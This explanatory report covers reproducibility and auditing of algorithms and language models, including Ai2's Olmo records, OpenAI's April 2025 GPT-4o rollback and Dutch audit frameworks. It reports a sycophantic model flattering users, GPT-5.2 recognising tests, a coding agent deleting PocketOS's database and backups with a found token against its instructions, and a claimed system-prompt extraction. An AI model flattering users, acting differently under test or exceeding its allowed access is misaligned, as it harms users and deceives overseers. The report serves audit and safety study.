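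De Zwart and the Participation Council made the more basic objection that the city should not score people this way at all. De Zwart doubted that a government may legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. The pilot could not have settled this disagreement. Even if the model had been perfectly even-handed, the council could still have objected to searching everyone's data for a small number of frauds. The bad result doesn't prove the council right either, since a better model might have passed.

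The city covered proportionality in the register, arguing that a more accurate model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. That addresses whether Smart Check is better than a caseworker, but not whether the city should score every applicant. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said such questions belong to politics or ethics and are "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

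An auditor can check whether elected representatives decided on the purpose before the work began, and whether they answered the objections of the people affected, but can't decide for them whether the purpose is acceptable. Amsterdam officials told the city council about Smart Check in March 2023, the month they had chosen to start the pilot. By the time councillors endorsed the decision to stop, in April 2024, the city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

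## An open language model and the records needed to reproduce it

Amsterdam had not kept everything it needed to recreate its tests of Smart Check, a small model. Language models learn from trillions of words, so their developers need far more records to follow the Nokia catalogue's guideline 6 on documentation.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, is one of the few developers that publish nearly all of these records. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small language models that Ai2 released on 30 November 2026 and that are fairly cheap to retrain. Ai2's Olmo 3, from late 2025, is a better guide to what a larger model requires. It has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

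### What Ai2 publishes

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training a 32-billion-parameter model. The model first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. It then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as maths and coding, and on another 100 billion that included very long documents. Further training turned it into models that reason through problems or chat with users. The software saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model, at intervals during training.

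| Record | What Ai2 publishes | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text used at every stage, and the larger pools it came from | Whether the model trained on a particular text, such as personal information or the answers to a test |
| Code | The software for filtering data and for training | Whether the filters remove what Ai2 says they remove |
| Settings | Batch sizes, learning rates and the length of each stage | Whether a rebuild follows the same recipe |
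| Intermediate versions | Checkpoints from each stage, including 1,707 for Olmicro | When a behaviour appeared during training |
| Training logs | Measurements made during the training runs | Whether a rebuild improves at the same rate as the original |
| Evaluations | Scores, test software and a tool that removes test questions from training data | Whether the published scores are right |

Small details in these records matter. The learning rate controls how much each batch of text changes a model. The team planned the 32-billion-parameter model's learning rate for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped training at 5.5 trillion. Anyone reproducing the model from the plan alone would train it on 430 billion tokens too many.

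The checkpoints let researchers test whether a pattern found in a finished model also appeared earlier in training. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid, a model Ai2 (2026) released in March with a different internal design. The researchers used the final versions to select a set of tokens on which Hybrid's advantage was larger than on the text as a whole. They then found the same pattern at all 29 earlier checkpoints they tested. With only the finished models, they could not have ruled out that the pattern was specific to the last checkpoint.

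Ai2 also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that traces parts of a model's answer back to its training data. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". The claim about "why" is too strong, because a match shows only that the model could have learned a phrase from a particular document. Showing that it did would require retraining the model without the document and checking whether the answer changed.

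People outside the project have used its records. The *OLMo* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a public database, classes the base model's training data as released and its use as documented. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained a different kind of language model on Olmo 3's main dataset and published code that regenerates the order in which its own models received the text. This is good evidence that outsiders can use the data, though *SwaFlow* did not try to rebuild Olmo 3.

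Researchers have also found gaps in Ai2's records. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the hash of an earlier released model, OLMo 2 1B, did not match the hash of the checkpoint that Ai2's documentation named as its source. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) notes that nobody documented how many training steps one of the final Olmo 3 models had completed. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) had to leave Olmo 3 out of a study of early learning because Ai2 had published no checkpoints between the start of training and step 1,000.

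These gaps show that even a developer trying to publish everything can lose track of which file came from where. Outsiders could find them only because Ai2 had published so much else, and none of them suggests that Ai2 was hiding anything.

### Repeating, rebuilding and confirming

"Reproducible" can mean that somebody can repeat one of a model's answers, rebuild the whole model, or confirm a finding about it with new data. The records needed and the cost are very different for each.

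| | Repeat an output | Rebuild the model | Confirm a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records needed | The exact model, prompt, settings, random seed, software version and hardware type | All the training data in order, code, settings, seeds and hardware setup | A precise statement of the finding, the test method and the scoring rules |
| Likely cost | A few dollars of computing | About $1,500 for the smallest Olmicro model; $2.75 million for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | Mostly the cost of collecting new test data |
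| Who could do it | Anyone with a suitable computer | A university lab for the small model; a large company or a government for the big one | Subject experts with access to the model |

Ettinger and colleagues base their $2.75 million estimate on about 56 days of training on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, a type of AI chip, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. The estimate includes time lost to crashes but little of the research that produced the recipe, so it is closer to the cost of rebuilding the model than of developing it. The updated version, Olmo 3.1, took another 21 days on 224 chips, which would add about $226,000 at the same price.

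The Olmicro figure is a rougher estimate. Ai2 reports that the first stage of training takes about a day on eight newer chips, and the later stages use about half as much text as the first. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, all the stages together would cost roughly $1,500. The largest Olmicro model takes a week to train on 128 chips, which would cost about $110,000 at the same rate.

An auditor who can't afford a full rebuild could retrain a short stretch from one checkpoint, using the recorded data for the next 1,000 steps, and compare the result with the developer's later checkpoint. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, the published training speed implies that this would take about 1,100 chip-hours, or $2,300. Choosing the stretch at random would make it risky for a developer to misreport any of the data. The checkpoint must include the training software's internal state as well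 as the model, or training will not resume properly. The *SwaFlow* team released 386 checkpoints of this kind.

Even an exact rebuild of a model can reproduce a mistaken conclusion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Ettinger and colleagues report 65.8% for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model and 65.6% for Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size. Someone who repeated this test would conclude that the two models program equally well. But the team had also set aside some tests until after the release so that it could not tune the model to them. On one of these, another set of programming problems called LBPP, Olmo 3 scored 21.8% and Qwen 2.5 scored 40.3%.

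Qwen may be better at harder problems, or it may have seen some of the answers in training. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because its developer published the finished model but not the training data. They can check Olmo 3's training data for the same problems.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Language models often don't give the same output when a run is repeated, even though a computer should give the same result for the same calculation. There are three reasons for this.

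The most familiar source of variation is sampling. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities. A developer can record the random seed to make the random choices repeatable, or set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token.

Answers can still vary at temperature zero because of floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle very large and very small numbers. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the result. A forum summary, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example, in which 10²⁰ is a one followed by 20 zeros:

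(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

When the computer adds 0.1 to the huge number in the first line, it rounds the 0.1 away. Rounding errors in a language model are far smaller, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. Since each token influences the next, the rest of the answer may then be different.

Something besides rounding must change the order of the sums from one run to the next. In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab argued that the main cause is server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time, but the researchers argued that this was mostly wrong. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A user's answer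 can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user cannot see or control.

The researchers rewrote the relevant calculations to run in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs before the change and only one after it. Morph, which sells AI software for editing code, estimates that full repeatability requires about 34% more computing. That is a lot for a busy commercial service, but an auditor could ask for it on a separate copy of the system used only for the test.

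The change also helped with training. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by having its own answers scored. Often one program writes the answers and another updates the model. Slides from UNC Charlotte summarise experiments in which small numerical differences between the two programs made training unstable. Training became stable when the differences fell to zero, although a statistical correction also helped.

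### How much difference an auditor could accept

An auditor can reasonably demand identical text when the developer controls everything that affects the arithmetic, including the model, software, hardware, seed and batch handling. A single different word then means that something has changed or the records are wrong. On an ordinary server, honest developers would fail this test, so the auditor should compare scores over many questions instead.

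In an invented example, a developer reports that its model answers 80.7% of 1,000 questions correctly. The auditor runs the same test five times and gets 79.6%, 79.8%, 80.1%, 80.2% and 80.3%. The average is 80.0%, and a sixth run would normally fall within about 0.9 points of it, so the developer's 80.7% is believable, but 82% would not be.

Ai2's own figures vary by about this much. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model scores 66.5% on HumanEval in the announcement and 65.8% in the technical report. Its scores on multiple-choice tests differ by at most 0.1 points between the two documents. Sampling could produce this pattern, because writing a program involves many more choices than picking an option, but so could a change in the test software.

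The auditor needs a wider tolerance when testing the model on new questions. If the auditor wrote 1,000 questions of the same difficulty, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3.5 points, so a score of 77% would be compatible with the developer's claim. A score of 70% would be strong evidence that the model had done well only on the original questions.

Setting a tolerance for a rebuilt model is harder, because it requires rebuilding the model several times to learn how much the results normally vary. Ten rebuilds of the smallest Olmicro model would cost about $15,000. Nobody is likely to spend the $27.5 million that ten rebuilds of Olmo 3 would cost, so an auditor would have to rely on short stretches of retraining or on the variation among smaller models.

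Averages are also the wrong measure for rare but serious failures, such as revealing a customer's private data. If 300 runs produce no such failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. On a service with a million requests a day, a rate just below 1% could still mean almost 10,000 failures a day.

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, argue that a single pass-or-fail test is not enough for such systems, and suggest combining repeated evaluation with measures of statistical confidence. They also note that companies increasingly use one language model to grade another, and cite a study which found that the grade could change when researchers rearranged the prompts and examples. More runs won't solve this problem, so the auditor also needs to keep records of the grader.

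### Closed models

Outsiders cannot run a closed model themselves. They send prompts to the company's servers and have to trust that the model has not changed. The company may update the model without renaming it, or withdraw it, and then nobody outside can repeat an earlier test. The company can still repeat the test if it has kept the old version, which it would also need to roll back a bad update.

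Users of open models can protect themselves against later changes to the default version. For *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), researchers downloaded the default version of each open model and recorded its hash. If a developer later replaces the default, anyone with the paper can use the hash to check whether they have the right files.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores what companies disclose about their main models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score in the latest edition, from December 2025, was 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each and, according to the same article, disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks.

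Five of the leading AI companies, all members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better. They earned about five times as many points as the rest on the part of the index that covers how companies build their models, including the data, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. One plausible reason is that business customers can insist on answers before they sign a contract.

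The index has limits as a guide to reproducibility. Ai2 was not among the 13 companies, so Olmo has no score to compare with theirs. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the index team prepared the other six. The index covers models from 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. A company can also earn points for unflattering disclosures, so a high score means outsiders know more about a model, not necessarily that the model is safer.

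### Records that can block a release

Software could catch an error like Ai2's mismatched hash before a release. In November 2026, Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how to apply responsible-AI principles in working systems. Many of the studies propose ways to create records automatically and to stop a release when one is missing.

A provenance record shows where a model came from. In one design, the software computes a hash for each dataset, script, settings file and model, then combines these into a single hash and stores it where nobody can change it without being noticed. If someone later changes one of the files, the combined hash no longer matches. A matching hash proves that the files are the ones the developer recorded, but not that the data was good or that the developer had permission to use it.

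An evidence bundle collects the provenance record, test results and approvals for one version of a system. Some designs link each item to the legal requirement it supports, which could help a company prepare the technical file that EU law requires for high-risk systems.

Software then checks the bundle against release rules, which a developer writes in a form that a computer can apply, such as "the released model's hash must match a checkpoint in the training log". If the evidence is missing or fails the check, the software blocks the release. The hash rule would have detected the mismatch in OLMo 2 1B, and a rule requiring the number of training steps would have detected the gap in Olmo 3. In one study in the review, the rules depend on the risk, so a high-risk model also needs fairness tests and human approval.

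Automatic rules are harder to skip near a deadline than the worksheets and checklists that staff rush through. But someone still has to choose the thresholds, and a computer will enforce an arbitrary one as strictly as a sensible one. Rules also go out of date when the law, the data or the system's use changes.

There is little evidence that these methods work in practice. Nirujan and colleagues found that many studies proposed designs or prototypes, while fewer tested them in realistic production settings or over long periods. Some of the tests measured only technical performance. For example, a phishing detection system identified changes in its incoming data within 18 seconds, but that speed does not show whether staff would respond well to the alarm. Other work in the review found that people start ignoring alarms when there are too many.

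The choice of studies also depended partly on judgement. When the reviewers read the full papers, their initial agreement on which to include was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved their differences by discussion, but another team might not have chosen the same 44 studies.

One study of 53,925 open-source projects found that developers were much more likely to adopt simple tools for tracking experiments than tools for monitoring a system after release. Another examined 85 projects that already used software for measuring fairness, protecting privacy or explaining a model's decisions. Their developers logged training progress and system performance but rarely kept fairness measures or results for different groups. A release rule that required those results would probably have blocked most of the 85 projects.

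## OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025

Release rules can block only failures that someone has thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after the new version did well in the company's tests and in a trial with users. The update was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started.

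OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and mainly attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. VentureBeat (2025) dates it to 29 April. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes training, testing and the decision to launch. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, had found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. Outsiders can't check either account's description of training without the company's records.

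### What changed in training

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff often test many small changes separately, then combine them and evaluate the resulting model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score the model's answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them.

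The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a poor business plan, and the model drafts an honest reply and a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Two new signals that reflect what users like each score the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

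| Weights | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
| Main signal 85%, one new signal 15% | 0.74 | 0.65 | Honest |
| Main signal 70%, both new signals 15% each | 0.68 | 0.69 | Flattering |

Either new signal would have passed if tested separately. The real case was more complicated because the changes to memory and data were not reward signals. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. To confirm the cause, the company would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time.

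### Why the update passed

The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

OpenAI had a clear guideline against sycophancy but no matching audit item, since none of the launch tests measured it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on it. Staff had also been discussing the risk for some time.

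The user trial was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get good ratings. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will get better ratings.

The best warning came from employees who spent time talking to the model before launch. Some of these expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good figures and launched the update. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

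A company can't cancel every update that somebody dislikes, but OpenAI could have turned the testers' vague doubts into a test. For example, the testers could have saved the replies that bothered them, and other people could have compared the old and new models' answers to 200 similar prompts without knowing which model had written which answer.

### The rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
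|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began sending the update to users |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model's behaviour was not acceptable, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first account |
| Friday 2 May | Published its second account |

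Users helped expose the problem. VentureBeat describes widespread reports that ChatGPT flattered users excessively and supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's staff were also monitoring early use of the model and internal signals over the weekend.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation. Staff can change it quickly, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it affects a model's answers less than further training does. The Sunday change reduced the harm while engineers prepared the full rollback. They needed a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

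OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it had not announced it prominently. Its release notes also lacked detail, so outsiders had few good ways to find out what had changed. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt and compared it with the one in use after the rollback.

### What OpenAI promised

The second account contains most of the promises. Here each is matched with records that an auditor could request.

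| Promise | Records that would show whether OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | A score and a threshold for every release |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch even if the figures look good | Launch decisions, including any release that staff delayed or cancelled |
| Offer some updates first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase | Invitations, dates and the volunteers' comments |
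| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Testers' notes and the response to each objection |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | The new tests, and a comparison of their results with real use |
| Test more of the Model Spec | A list that matches its rules to tests |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | A public notice for every update |

In the first account, OpenAI also promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight and to let them choose among several default personalities.

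There is good evidence that OpenAI began to measure sycophancy. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the training scores and the test results, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader, so an auditor should have people read a sample of the replies.

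In October 2025 OpenAI also added a test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. In August 2026 it published safety results for an update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, including its first dedicated tests for users under 18. OpenAI had promised this kind of notice, but one example doesn't show that every update gets one. Published scores also can't show whether OpenAI kept its promises about blocking launches and recruiting volunteers, because the evidence for those is in internal records.

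### How guardrails and rollback work

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 recommended measures from 13 documents on AI risk. Fifty concern monitoring after release and 30 concern responding to incidents, but only eight concern staged deployment, in which a developer must confirm that a system is safe before expanding access to it. The researchers did not assess which measures work.

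These measures depend on one another. Monitoring software tracks a metric, and staff must act when it crosses a threshold. A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before they do. To roll back, staff need a stored earlier version, somebody with the authority to restore it and a practised procedure.

| Part | What an auditor could check | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Give the monitoring software 100 sycophantic replies and 100 ordinary ones, and count its mistakes | No launch test measured sycophancy |
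| Threshold | Confirm that somebody set it before the release, and calculate how often chance alone would cross it | Staff relied on judgement |
| Staged release | Compare the dates and user numbers with the plan, and find the test result that justified each expansion | A small trial, then a full release over two days |
| Stored earlier version | Load it on a separate copy of the system and repeat an old test | OpenAI had kept one |
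| Person with authority | Without warning, ask the person on duty to stop the copy | Staff changed the system prompt on a Sunday night |
| Rehearsed procedure | Time a complete drill against a limit set in advance | The full rollback took about 24 hours |

The check on authority is the same one suggested earlier for the US defence projects. The stored version must be able to resume the job. That was easy for ChatGPT, but switching off a government algorithm can be costly.

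Like the housing office's alarm, the threshold needs a large enough sample. Suppose graders normally label 5% of replies sycophantic, and the company will stop a release if the figure exceeds 7%. With a sample of 200 replies, chance alone would cause a false alarm roughly one time in ten, but with 2,000 replies it would very rarely do so.

A few thousand users could supply those 2,000 replies. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a 1% stage would have reached about 5 million people. But some harms take time to appear, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Each stage therefore needs a minimum duration as well as a minimum sample size.

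More rollout stages alone would probably not have caught the problem with the April update. The A/B test was already a small first stage, and the new version did well in it because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

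(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total to support the same claim.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for a side effect, how many patients they studied and for how long. The first question matters most for GPT-4o, because even a million clean test results could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic if no grader was checking for it.

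The trials must also be independent. A tester who runs 300 prompts 100 times each gets 30,000 results but tests only 300 situations. If no prompt ever fails, the tester can be confident only that fewer than about 1% of such prompts cause frequent failures. Running each prompt once isn't enough either. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling (2026)* found that a few runs per prompt substantially underestimated how often models failed. Even at temperature zero, repeated runs produced failures about 5.5% of the time.

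Test prompts that differ from real use weaken the result further. A model might give dangerously flattering answers to 1% of requests for personal advice and never fail otherwise. If such requests make up 20% of real use but only 150 of the 30,000 test prompts, the test has a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) of finding no failures. The tester would then report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when the real rate was 20 in 10,000. After the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

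Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test. The model classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use.

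The researchers, who work at OpenAI, therefore tried a more realistic method. They took real conversations from users who had allowed this use of their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and an automated grader checked it for misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers compared these forecasts with its behaviour in real use.

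The method was much better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts at predicting whether a type of prohibited content would become more or less common. It got the direction right for 12 of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

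Some of the method's errors were large. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, down from 12.6 for the previous model, but the actual figure was 32.1. A company that trusted the forecast would still have needed an alarm on live traffic to detect the increase. The method also simulates only one reply at a time, and a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

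Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. When the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts with that much error can show which failures are common, but they are a poor basis for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

In September 2026, OpenAI expanded the limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

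### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring the earlier GPT-4o changed only ChatGPT's later answers. OpenAI had found that the withdrawn version could fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. If a user resigned on Saturday because ChatGPT had praised the idea, the rollback on Monday did not undo the resignation. To help such users, a company would have to search its records for the worst conversations and contact the people involved, which raises privacy problems. OpenAI describes no such effort in either account.

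The problem is greater with agents, AI systems that use software tools to take actions. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car-rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cites PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the agent deleted the database and the backups with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

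Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. Such an instruction is a weak guardrail because it works only if the model follows it. A guardrail built into software that the agent cannot override is stronger.

Railway, the hosting company, had such a guardrail, but it didn't cover the route the agent used. Abdelwahab gives the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command directly to Railway's servers, they deleted the database immediately. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer, and the token gave it control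 of the whole account.

Another customer had lost data through the same command on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, according to the support thread *Postgress volume lost (2026)*. Railway did recover PocketOS's database, and it now delays all such deletions by 48 hours. The car-rental businesses had still spent 30 hours without their software.

An auditor who tested the undo button on Railway's website would have seen it work. The audit item should therefore cover every route to a destructive action, including routes that only programs use.

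### Sorting an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them

*Revisable by Design (2026)* distinguishes an agent's own state, such as its notes and plans, from the changes it has made in the world. A developer can always restore the agent's state, but whether anyone can undo its changes to the world depends on what the agent did.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes. The table gives an example of each from their experiments.

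| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database |
| Restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there before | Committing a change to a project's version history |
| Compensable | A further action gets close enough, at a known cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing a partly prepared set of code changes |
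| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Overwriting database rows without keeping a copy |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if somebody recorded the whole state, the agent already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message fails the third condition as soon as somebody reads it. The agent can then send a correction, but *Task-State Governance (2026)* treats this as compensation rather than reversal. The paper also proposes that software should clearly mark the steps it can't undo, so that users don't trust an "undo" button too much.

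Restoring an earlier state can destroy later work. A company that restores last night's database, for example, can lose every booking made since. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and somebody then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later change, in all four versions of the test. Software that merged the two histories kept the later change, and left the decision to a person when both edits affected the same line.

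Waghmare and Sufi gave draft ratings to 536 tools that agents can use, and classed 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help, only 75 stayed the same. Of the other 73, 67 moved to a more serious class, so the true number of irreversible tools could be higher.

The classes can determine when an agent must ask for permission. The researchers applied such a rule to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rule would have paused the agent before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have caught 18. Their rule caught the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. Both rules triggered about 1.6 permission requests per ordinary task, and people who get that many may start approving them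 without reading them.

Other researchers borrow an idea from databases, which can cancel a half-finished transaction. *POLAR (2026)* describes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and, if the plan fails, carries out these actions in reverse order. STRATUS keeps a list of its agents' actions so that a separate agent can undo them.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found some form of rollback in only 27. That count includes systems that can restore only the agent's own memory, so even fewer can undo a payment or a deletion. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of everything an agent can change, then watch staff reverse a sample of those changes on a copy of the system after someone else has done further work there.

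## State auditors' tests of government algorithms

National audit offices have a legal right to inspect the records of public bodies, whereas outsiders have no right to see OpenAI's internal records. The Dutch and American offices have published criteria for judging algorithms and applied them to government systems. They saw far more internal evidence than outside auditors usually do, but they used it mainly to check how agencies managed their systems and learned much less about how the systems affected people.

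### A framework made from existing standards

In 2020 almost every Dutch ministry was working on its own guidelines for algorithms, but almost none had a complete list of the algorithms it used. The Netherlands Court of Audit wanted one practical set of criteria. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) describes how the court built the set from existing standards, discussed definitions with 30 experts and tried the result on three algorithms. The governance questions draw on COBIT, a standard for managing IT, and the privacy questions draw on the EU's data protection law. The IT questions draw on an international security standard and the Dutch government's security rules. The questions about models and data draw on machine-learning research and practice.

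The Netherlands Court of Audit defines an algorithm broadly, as a set of rules that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. The definition covers a simple decision tree for housing benefit as well as machine learning. Any organisation can download the Court's *Audit framework for algorithms* (2021) as a spreadsheet, and *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* presents it to audit offices in other countries.

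The version printed in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), has 63 questions, each paired with a risk. Eight concern governance, 24 the model and data, 15 privacy and 16 IT controls. The Court covered ethics by writing seven principles and linking 51 of the questions to at least one of them, rather than by adding separate ethics questions. It linked 28 questions to the protection of privacy and data, four to fairness and one to human control over decisions. An auditor who works through the list will learn more about access rights than about fairness, although the number of questions on a topic does not measure its importance.

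One of the risks is unlawful access to the algorithm. Suppose an employee who can change the rules for state pensions moves to another department but keeps the old access rights. The control is a procedure for updating access rights whenever somebody leaves or changes jobs, and the audit question is whether the organisation does this. An auditor can compare the list of accounts with the personnel records. If 12 accounts can change the pension rules and two belong to people who left last year, the control has failed. (These figures are invented.)

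The questions about bias are harder to answer. To address the risk that a model treats particular people or groups systematically worse, auditors ask whether the organisation ensures that its choices about the model create no bias. The framework does not specify which groups to compare, how to measure a difference or how large a difference is acceptable, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same model.

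### Nine algorithms in use

In 2022 the Court used the framework to audit nine algorithms. It looked for algorithms that had a large effect on citizens or businesses and that it thought most likely to be used irresponsibly. It also wanted a variety of policy areas and techniques, and excluded pilots and algorithms no longer in use. Because the Court selected for risk, the results do not show what share of all government algorithms would pass.

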